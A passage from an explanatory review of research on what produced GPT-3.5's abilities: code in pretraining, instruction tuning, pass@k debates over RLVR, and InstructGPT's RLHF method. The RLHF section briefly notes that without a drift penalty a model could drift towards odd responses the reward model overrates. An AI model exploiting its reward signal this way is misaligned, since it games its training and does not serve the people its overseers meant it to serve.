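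### Standalone code and code mixed with explanation

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and divided it into seven domains, two of which contain code. The "Code" domain has standalone functions and programs, mainly from GitHub, without comments or explanations. The "Code-NL" (natural language) domain has code mixed with English, such as notebooks, question-and-answer pages and worked problems in finance or science.

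For example, a function that computes compound interest belongs in the first domain. A web page that explains compound interest, derives the formula and gives the same function belongs in the second. Most earlier researchers would have counted both as code.

The researchers then removed the first domain and kept the second. They held the budget fixed by enlarging all the other domains in proportion. The main model was a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts.

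The model trained with standalone code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, on average, than the model trained without it. The difference was small on school mathematics, where the model trained with code scored 0.4% higher on GSM8K and 3% lower on CMath, a similar Chinese test. On harder problems, it scored 22.64% lower on MATH (a set of competition problems), 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench and 71.53% lower on Minerva-Math.

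These figures must be relative. A drop of 71.53 percentage points on Minerva-Math would require a score of at least 71.53% without code, and none of the paper's smaller models scored above 19% on it. The paper shows the main model's scores only in a chart but lists those of the smaller models. The model with 32 experts scored 26.4% with code and 33.6% without on 500 problems from MATH. The difference is 7.2 points, or 21% of the higher score, so the figure of 22.64% for MATH probably represents a gap of about 7 points.

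The table shows scores in percent for all four smaller models. The last two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

| Model | MATH, with code | MATH, without | OlympiadBench, with code | OlympiadBench, without | Mathematics average, with code | Mathematics average, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 31.6 | 32.9 |
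| 5 billion parameters | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| 1 billion parameters | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 20.1 | 25.1 |

The results from these models only partly support the conclusions of Zhao and colleagues, who write that the models confirm them. All four did better on MATH without code, which is good evidence of a real effect. On OlympiadBench, where the main model did much worse with code, all four did better with it. On Minerva-Math, two did better with code and two without.

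The average gap is also smaller than in the main model, at 3% to 6% for three of the four. For the smallest model it is 20%, but that figure looks unreliable because the model's individual scores average about 24% with code and 25% without. These results suggest that standalone code modestly reduced mathematics performance, and that the very large losses on the hardest tests may be specific to one pair of models.

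The result depends heavily on what replaced the code. If code made up a fifth of the original mixture, removing it would let every other domain grow by a quarter, including mathematics and the mixed material. The model without code was therefore trained on more mathematics, a trade-off the researchers acknowledge. Their result shows that standalone code helps with mathematics less than an equal amount of the other data does, though it may still help somewhat.

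The 10 trillion tokens are also the size of the corpus, and the models probably trained on much less. The appendix lists 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, that would be about 400 billion tokens, similar to the longest runs at Cohere.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains in earlier studies to material that mixes code or mathematics with explanation. This explanation is plausible and fits the Cohere result on notebooks and forum threads, but they did not test it directly, because they never trained a model without the mixed material.

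Their main positive evidence comes from mathematical text. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to pick out mathematical documents laid out like code, with numbered steps, indentation and separate cases. They replaced part of the mathematics data with these documents, keeping the total amount the same. The average score on mathematics rose by 17.56%, again in relative terms, with gains of 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench. GSM8K fell by 6.29%, and programming scores hardly changed.

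The large gains on difficult problems suggest that a model can get much of the supposed benefit of code from well-organised mathematics, but the organisation may not have caused them. The selected documents were also about five times as long as those in the comparison set (2,821 against 531 in the paper's measure of length) and had more steps in each derivation. Longer and more detailed solutions might help whatever their layout.

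### Which property of code could help?

If models do learn to reason from code, one way to find out which part of it they learn from is to work backwards from their answers. Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if a given document had counted for more in training. They applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens.

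For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were different for each question. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, and they often demonstrated a method, such as how to find the slope of a line, in text or code. Code was prominent among these documents, but also among those that made the right answers less likely. The results suggest that models can learn a general procedure from code and from explanations in prose. However, influence functions give only approximate estimates, and the researchers did not check them by retraining the models without the documents.

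*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested which properties of code help models reason. It built matching sets of instructions in ten programming languages, altered either the structure or the meaning of the code, and tuned models from five families on each version. Altering the structure generally hurt performance more than altering the meaning, particularly in mathematics and programming. Pseudocode, an informal outline of a program that no computer can run, could work as well as real code, which suggests that the exact syntax matters little. But the models had already been pretrained, so the experiments measure what code adds during tuning rather than pretraining.

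Researchers have also tried starting with simple rules instead of programs. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained a model briefly on short sequences of meaningless symbols produced by simple algorithms. The model had to sort the symbols in some sequences, for example, and repeat them without duplicates in others. They then pretrained it in the usual way on text, code or mathematics.

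A small amount of this data was enough to have an effect. After a warm-up of 2.1 million tokens, a model needed only 55% as much web text to reach the same loss as a model without the warm-up. The figure was 67% for code and, with a longer warm-up, 86% for mathematics. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters also benefited. In small diagnostic tests, the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols, so the models had learned something from the order.

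*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) looks for effects on reasoning. Its warm-up data simulates a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. The model reads a series of operations and has to predict what remains on the stack. For example, if a program adds A and B, removes one item and then adds C, A and C remain.

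The models had 135 million and 360 million parameters, and the warm-up was about 1% of the pretraining data. After pretraining on web text, the models were tuned on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, the smaller model's F1 score rose by 3.9 points. The gains came from questions in which each step depends on the one before, with no consistent gain on questions that compare two separate facts.

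Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the proposed mechanism of keeping track of changing values. It gives the idea some support, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item to go in is the first to come out. A queue also requires a model to keep track of what is in memory, so practice at this is apparently not enough to produce the benefit.

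The stack data helped most when it came before the web text. Mixing the two was much less effective, and using the stack data after pretraining gave no benefit. Aryabumi and colleagues also got their best reasoning scores by starting with code. OpenAI trained the first Codex models on text first and then code, and its order for code-davinci-002 is unknown.

The models with and without the warm-up predicted web text about equally well but differed in reasoning after tuning, so pretraining loss can't fully explain what a model can learn later. It is still a good explanation for much of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but a change in the kind of data could have had effects that don't show up in the loss.

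### Why the studies disagree

The table summarises the four studies that varied the amount of real code in pretraining.

| Study | Model size | Tokens | Design | Effect of code outside programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2.6 billion parameters | About 26.5 billion without code, 42 billion with | Code added, with no control for extra training | Small gains on exams, large loss in reading comprehension |
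| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 132 to 264 billion | Fixed budget and code added | Better at formal output and arithmetic, worse at language and facts |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | 470 million and 2.8 billion | 200 or 400 billion in the main comparisons | Fixed budget | Reasoning up to 8.8% better, knowledge often worse |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 and 5 billion, and mixtures of experts | Not stated | Fixed budget, with mixed code and text kept | Mathematics 14.38% worse in the main model |

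The studies probably disagree in large part because they define code differently. Aryabumi and colleagues included markup in the code for some of their best models and removed StackExchange from their text-only data. Zhao and colleagues put such material in the mixed domain and gave it to every model. Petty and colleagues used ordinary GitHub files, including comments, and suspected that pairing code with English descriptions might matter. Removing programs, comments and forum threads together will cause a larger drop in performance than removing only the programs.

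The experiments also replaced code with different kinds of text. Cohere used general text, which contains relatively little mathematics. Zhao and colleagues used text that included a carefully filtered collection of proofs, derivations and solved problems. Both results could easily be right, because code may be better than average web text for learning to reason but worse than a good mathematics textbook.

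The results also differ because the benchmarks do. In one study, "reasoning" means choosing a sensible ending, in another it means solving competition problems, and in a third it means filling in a logical formula. Studies that test similar things agree more. Code tends to reduce factual knowledge when it displaces a lot of text, and it can help with formal structure. Even arithmetic and mathematics benchmarks test different skills, because multiplying two long numbers doesn't require understanding a word problem.

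The effect of code may also depend on model size, and results from small models can mislead. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with a different kind of data, web text filtered for educational content. On a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the filtered text raised accuracy by 5.0 points in a model with 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points in a model with 1 billion.

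Their study provides less evidence about code itself. All nine of their data mixtures contained code, at only three levels (25%, 35% and 45%). The share of curated material, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, rose with the share of code, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

They did measure whether a mixture that gives good scores after pretraining also gives good scores after instruction tuning. This matters for GPT-3.5, since most people used it only after tuning. Across 20 benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.59 for the larger model. It was 0.99 for HellaSwag but negative for a test of word meanings. With nine mixtures, a correlation must be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so many of these figures are uncertain. Still, they suggest that an advantage from pretraining often remains after tuning, but not always.

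### What the experiments imply for GPT-3.5

The gains from code in these experiments are much too small to account for GPT-3.5's improvement. Code-davinci-002 solved 63.1% of GSM8K problems with chain-of-thought, about four times as many as LaMDA, which had performed about as well as davinci. The largest reasoning gain in a well-controlled experiment was 8.8%, for the Cohere models on easier tasks. If code had a similar effect in GPT-3.5, most of the improvement must have come from something else.

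Nobody has published a comparison of pretraining with and without code on a model anywhere near the size of GPT-3. The largest dense model in these studies has 5 billion parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. When GPT-3.5 came out, chain-of-thought prompting helped only in very large models, so code might also have had an effect at GPT-3's size that doesn't appear in small models.

The paper by Zhao and colleagues partly answers this objection. Their model with 5 billion parameters scored 64.6% on GSM8K with standalone code and 63.1% without, a difference that could be chance. So a much smaller model, trained without standalone code, matched code-davinci-002. Removing the mathematics domain instead of the code lowered the score to 44.3%. On this test, mathematical text mattered far more than standalone code, as expected if models learn to reason largely from worked solutions.

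However, the model trained without standalone code could still program. It solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval, the programming test on which Codex had scored 28.8% and GPT-3 zero. It must have learned to program from the mixed material or from code elsewhere in its data. Its exposure to code was therefore more like Codex's than davinci's, so its good score on GSM8K doesn't show that a model can reach that level with almost no code.

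The distinction between standalone code and code mixed with explanation also makes the original hypothesis harder to test, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much explanation came with its code. If GPT-3.5 learned to reason from the mixed code, Fu and colleagues were right to suspect the programming data, but the ability may not have come from the programs in it.

The experiments therefore suggest that code could plausibly have contributed to GPT-3.5's reasoning but probably wasn't the main cause. To determine how much it contributed, OpenAI would have to train two more models of the same size on the same data, one with the programs removed and one with both the programs and the text that explains them removed.

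## Did instruction tuning add new abilities or make existing ones easier to use?

Suppose a user types "Suggest three names for a bakery" and nothing else. The invented responses in this table illustrate how three of OpenAI's models tended to behave.

| Model | Invented response |
|---|---|
| davinci | "Suggest three names for a pet shop. Suggest three names for a hair salon." |
| code-davinci-002 | A Python function called suggest_names, with the request as a comment above it |
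| text-davinci-002 | "The Flour Pot, Golden Crust, Rise and Shine" |

Davinci continues a request as if it were the first line of a worksheet. Code-davinci-002 was trained on many programs in which a line of English describes the code beneath it, so it is likely to continue the request with a program. OpenAI used FeedME to train text-davinci-002 to carry out requests.

If the prompt began with two answered requests, one with three names for a bookshop and one with three names for a café, all three models would probably suggest names for the bakery. The base models could already produce suitable names, but names were not the most likely continuation of the bakery request on its own.

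When Ouyang and colleagues asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT tried to explain the list's purpose. The researchers picked the prompt to show this difference, but they noted that GPT-3 answered the question about half of the time. In a case like this, tuning makes an existing ability more reliable. The dispute is over cases where the base model succeeds very rarely or not at all.

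### The trade between instructions and examples

Ye and colleagues' tests showed the same pattern as the bakery example. The model text-davinci-002 did better than its base model on most language tasks when the prompt contained no examples, but worse on most when it contained three.

The base model can infer the task from the examples, which explains why it matches the tuned model but not why it outperforms it. Tuning must have made the model worse at something, probably at continuing a pattern set by the prompt.

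A likely cause is that most of the tuning data consisted of single requests, so the model got little practice learning from solved examples in a prompt. OpenAI's contractors did write some training prompts for InstructGPT that contained an instruction and several solved examples, but OpenAI has not disclosed how common such prompts were in the data for text-davinci-002.

Examples also narrowed the gap in human ratings but did not close it. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time over plain GPT-3, and 71% of the time over GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt meant to help it follow instructions. This InstructGPT model had also been trained with RLHF, so instruction tuning alone may not explain the remaining gap.

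### Tests on unseen tasks

Google's FLAN experiments isolate instruction tuning better than any comparison of OpenAI's models, because the researchers had both the base model and the tuning data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), they tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on about 60 public datasets rewritten as instructions. They grouped the datasets by type of task and, to test the model on one type, left that whole group out of the tuning. For instance, a model tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another had seen no such task during tuning.

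The tuned model did much better than its base model on types of task left out of the tuning, even without examples in the prompt, and it beat the larger GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers tuned on the same datasets without the instructions, so the model had learned something about instructions and had not simply improved through practice on similar text. But instruction tuning lowered scores on unseen tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers suspected that the training tasks used up the small models' capacity.

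T0, from a collaboration led by Hugging Face, had only 11 billion parameters. According to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets. T0 is based on T5, whose design differs from GPT-3's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The result still suggests that a model can benefit from it without being very large.

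Flan-PaLM is the best evidence that instruction tuning doesn't have to damage few-shot performance. Chung and colleagues tuned the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 1,836 tasks, and its five-shot MMLU score rose from 69.3% to 72.2%, whereas text-davinci-002 scored lower than its base model on the same exam. Flan-PaLM's tuning data included prompts with worked examples as well as bare instructions, which fits the idea that a model gets worse at formats left out of its tuning data. Chung and colleagues also found that tuning without chain-of-thought solutions made models worse at chain-of-thought reasoning, and that adding nine datasets of such solutions prevented this. OpenAI's tuning data may have contained few of them, which would explain why text-davinci-002 fell behind its base model on GSM8K.

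The kind of instructions used for tuning also matters. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and tested both versions on requests from OpenAI's customers. Both did slightly worse than GPT-3 tuned on the contractors' demonstrations, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. About 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which make up most of the public collections. A model that handles unseen academic tasks well may therefore still do poorly on what people ask for.

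In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people rate news summaries by ten language models. With no examples in the prompt, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters did about as well as the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They concluded that instruction tuning mattered more than size for summarizing without examples. The small model is unlikely to have had more language ability than one 500 times its size, so the two tied mainly because an instruction alone did a poor job of bringing out the large model's abilities. Summarization was also not a new task for OpenAI's tuned models, since it made up about 4% of the categorised InstructGPT prompts.

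### Prior knowledge against the examples in the prompt

The examples in a few-shot prompt can help a model by cueing a task it has already learned or by teaching it a rule it could not have learned before. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, separated these two effects by using examples that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. They tested GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM models.

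In one experiment, researchers swapped the labels on the examples in the prompt, so that a favorable film review was labeled "negative" and an unfavorable one "positive". A model that relies on its prior knowledge will still call the next favorable review positive, while one that learns from the examples will call it negative. The researchers scored answers against the original labels, so a low score meant the model had followed the examples.

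Small models mostly ignored the swapped labels in their prompts, while large models could follow them. When every label was wrong, code-davinci-002's score fell from 90% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This base model was already good at learning a rule from its prompt, even one that contradicted its training.

In another experiment, the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so the model had to work out from the examples which word went with which kind of review.

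Flan-PaLM is an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, so comparing the two shows what instruction tuning changed. Flan-PaLM was better at learning meaningless labels from examples, but worse at following examples whose labels had been swapped. Tuning had therefore improved its use of examples in general, but made it harder for examples to override a word's usual meaning. This helps most users, who want labels such as "positive" to mean what they normally do. A similar change in text-davinci-002 could have contributed to its weaker few-shot scores.

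### How much can a model learn from a little data?

None of these experiments settles whether instruction tuning created new abilities. A model that does well on an unseen task may have learned to carry out instructions in general, or it may already have been able to do the task and learned only to recognise the request.

Fu and colleagues favoured the view that instruction tuning made existing abilities easier to use, because it uses so little data. InstructGPT's behaviour partly supports this view. The model could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were very rare in its tuning data, so it must have learned French and programming in pretraining.

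The argument works well for knowledge, since a few thousand responses in English can't teach a model French. It works less well for skills, because a small amount of information can produce a large change in behaviour. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, yet programs given little more than those rules have become stronger than any human by playing against themselves. A few demonstrations could also teach a model to combine two skills it had never used together, and it is unclear whether that would be a new ability.

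In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested how little data is enough for instruction tuning. They tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Raters judged its responses as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases, and as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43%. *LIMA* proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, while tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people.

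LIMA is strong evidence that a model needs few examples to become a passable assistant. It is weaker evidence about ability, because raters compared responses to everyday requests, where tone and layout strongly affect which response people prefer. LIMA and text-davinci-003 also had different base models.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2024) used prompting alone, with no tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a short description of a helpful assistant and three model answers before the user's question. On their own test, base models prompted this way could match or beat versions that developers had tuned, including one that had been through RLHF. They also compared base and tuned models token by token. At most positions in a tuned model's response, the base model would have chosen the same token. The differences were mainly in stylistic words, such as "However" or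 the opening of a safety warning.

The token comparison makes the models look more alike than they are in use. At each position, the base model was given everything the tuned model had written so far, and a good opening makes a good continuation much more likely. If the tuned model's first sentence sets out the right approach to a problem, the base model may predict nearly every token after it, even if it could not have written that sentence itself. Reasoning may depend on a few such choices. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues on similar grounds that reasoning is less superficial than earlier comparisons suggested.

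Other critics asked whether a small amount of tuning is enough for a model to perform at its best. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes two critiques, by Raghavendra and colleagues and by Nathan Lambert, which found that scores on many tasks continue to rise with much more tuning. If tuning only taught a format, the scores should level off quickly.

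Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis was too vague to test. They propose measuring the length of the shortest computer program that can reach a certain score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed. If a very short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task was already in the model.

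By this measure, pretrained models already have a lot of ability. On GSM8K, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. When the researchers tried to adapt a 7-billion-parameter version with random weights, it scored at most 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

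But the same experiments show that tuning did more than choose a format. The researchers' best score on GSM8K with the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, which took a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers finished all their later training, the model reached 82.8% with a tiny program. Some of this gain may come from GSM8K's training problems, which the developers included in the later training. The measure also ignores computation, so a short program that trains a model for weeks would count as a small change.

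The results for factual knowledge are more one-sided. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which trying to teach models new facts during fine-tuning made them more likely to invent things. The hypothesis therefore holds up well for facts and style but less well for reasoning.

### Success over many attempts

Since 2025, most of the dispute has been about a different kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a solution to a problem, and a program checks the final answer against a known one or runs tests on the code. The reward is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails. In the RLHF that OpenAI used, the reward came from a model fitted to human preferences, so a response could score well by being clear, polite or persuasive. Because RLVR rewards only correct answers, it is a better test of whether reinforcement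 learning can create an ability to reason, but we can infer little from it about what RLHF did to GPT-3.5.

Researchers usually measure what a model can do with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26%. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves A, and it solves B with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%, so its average pass@256 is 99.7%. Training then raises A to 95% and lowers B to zero. Pass@1 rises to 47.5% because the model solves A much more reliably, but pass@256 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve B.

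In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and does not teach it new ways to reason.

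To test whether the base models were just guessing, they also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already likely under the base model is much more limited, since it comes from responses to only two problems.

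The same study found that supervised tuning could extend what a model can solve. Distillation, which means tuning a model on long solutions written by a stronger one, raised its pass@k above the base model's at every k. This counts against the general claim that tuning only unlocks abilities. FeedME trained text-davinci-002 on the best outputs of all OpenAI's models. If some of those outputs came from a model that was better at a task than code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 could have learned something new from them.

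Another conceptual problem with pass@k is that a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so even a very weak model would eventually write a correct proof given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within at most about a thousand attempts. Whether an ability is "new" then depends on how many attempts one allows, and a solution that turns up once in 500 attempts is of little use to someone who gets one response.

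### Replies to the pass@k result

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. This matters more as k, the number of attempts, grows. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition used in many of these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts.

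Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. The result depends on another language model's grading of the reasoning, some of which the researchers checked by hand. It is also hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' finding that lucky guesses were few on GSM8K, though guessing is probably a bigger problem on harder tests, where correct solutions are rarer.

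Another reply is that pass@k can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tracked the problems that its base version had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

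Some of the apparent gains could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a later success does not prove that training taught it anything. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult tests. Their method based on this idea solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME (63.3%), compared with 16 (53.3%) for the base model and 14 (46.7%) for ordinary training.

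Ordinary training can't learn from such problems, for a reason that Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out. The most common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successes get an advantage of about +1.7, which makes them more likely, and the failures get about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues avoided this with a rule that penalises failed attempts even when none succeed.

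Cai and colleagues instead tuned the model on a teacher's solutions before applying reinforcement learning. They did this in three rounds, each time picking 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Because the method is partly distillation from the teacher, the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone can extend a model's abilities.

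### Experiments with known pretraining

These studies use models with undisclosed or enormous training data, so researchers can't be sure what the base model had already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining small, 100-million-parameter models only on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths and required every step of a solution to be correct.

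On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues also found. On longer problems, it could raise pass@128 as well. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond those in the pretraining data, worked best and also helped with problems of up to 20. Reinforcement learning carried a model's skills over to a new setting when 1% of the pretraining data was about that setting, but not when 0.1% or less was.

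This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, because the researchers knew exactly what data the model had seen. It also explains much of the disagreement, since mathematics and programming are common in the pretraining data of modern models, and tests in those subjects therefore mostly measure practice on familiar material. The main reservation is that the models had less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters.

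The extension seems to consist of combining known steps in longer or different ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and arrange the operations in ways it had not practised. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models trained separately on two mathematical skills often became good at both but usually failed at problems that required them together, and they almost never solved problems that called for a new strategy.

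*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested directly whether reinforcement learning produces new strategies, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. Models that had been taught only one method never invented the other, and they levelled off at about 50% or 60% on longer problems however much reinforcement learning they got. Models that had been taught both reached at least 95%, because they came to use the right method for each kind of problem.

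### The most recent results

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues argue that later training usually leaves a model's internal features almost as pretraining made them, so the model mostly improves on problems those features already suit. They demonstrated this with an image classifier that had seen some classes far more often than others. Reinforcement learning on the rare classes at first widened the range of images it could classify, but then narrowed that range as the network forgot the common classes. A network that started from random weights did not show this narrowing. They think the same effect explains why language models gain on unfamiliar tasks and lose on familiar ones.

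Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of RLVR on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128. They also trained simple classifiers to detect, from the model's internal activity, whether a solution contained a planted mistake. The classifiers worked about equally well at every stage, so the model's representation of mistakes had apparently not improved. That is consistent with training that only makes good solutions more likely, but they tested one small model, one subject and one kind of internal information.

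*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how a model can lose solutions. If a problem has a rare correct approach and a common wrong one, the model may not try the correct approach in a few attempts, and training then settles on a different approach. These losses should occur mostly on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, like problem B in the example above.

Nobody published a comparison of this kind for code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, though it would have been simple to run with a few hundred attempts per problem from each model. If text-davinci-002 had solved problems that its base model never solved, that would have shown that FeedME added new abilities. The published scores give little sign of this in reasoning, where the base model did better even on one attempt when it had worked examples. FeedME clearly made useful responses to plain requests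 much more likely. On that point, Fu and colleagues' claim that tuning unlocks abilities was right about GPT-3.5, but distillation and the experiments with known pretraining show that it is not true of tuning in general.

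## What did RLHF change, and what accuracy did it cost?

The InstructGPT experiments are the best evidence about RLHF from this period, because OpenAI had every intermediate version of the model and published scores for each. But the experiments started from the 2020 GPT-3, so they show what RLHF did to a predecessor of GPT-3.5.

### The InstructGPT method

Ouyang and colleagues first tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' demonstrations, going through them 16 times. The model got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after the first pass, but they continued because raters preferred the responses of models that had trained for longer.

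Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. The reward model r reads a prompt x and a response y and produces a number. For each pair, its training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability. If the first response scores one point higher, the reward model is predicting a 73% chance that a person will prefer it.

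Reward models trained on the choices of some groups of contractors predicted 72.4% of those groups' choices and 69.6% of a new group's choices. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve.

In the last stage, PPO trains the language model on customers' prompts, adjusting it to increase

E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(z)].

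E stands for an average, and the expression has three terms:

- The reward, r(x, y), pushes the model towards responses that people would prefer.
- The drift penalty compares the probability of the response under the model in training, π_RL, with its probability under the supervised model it started from, π_SFT. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If a response has 100 tokens and each has become twice as likely, the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × ln 2 ≈ 1.4 points of reward. Without it, the model could drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates.
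- The pretraining term rewards the model for predicting z, a passage from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight such passages for every response the model wrote.

OpenAI called the version without the pretraining term "PPO" and the version with it "PPO-ptx". The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx.

### Preference, truthfulness and invented facts

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the supervised model 73% of the time. Both models had learned from demonstrations, so this is a fairly direct measure of what RLHF added. Raters even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, and adding the pretraining term made little difference to the ratings.

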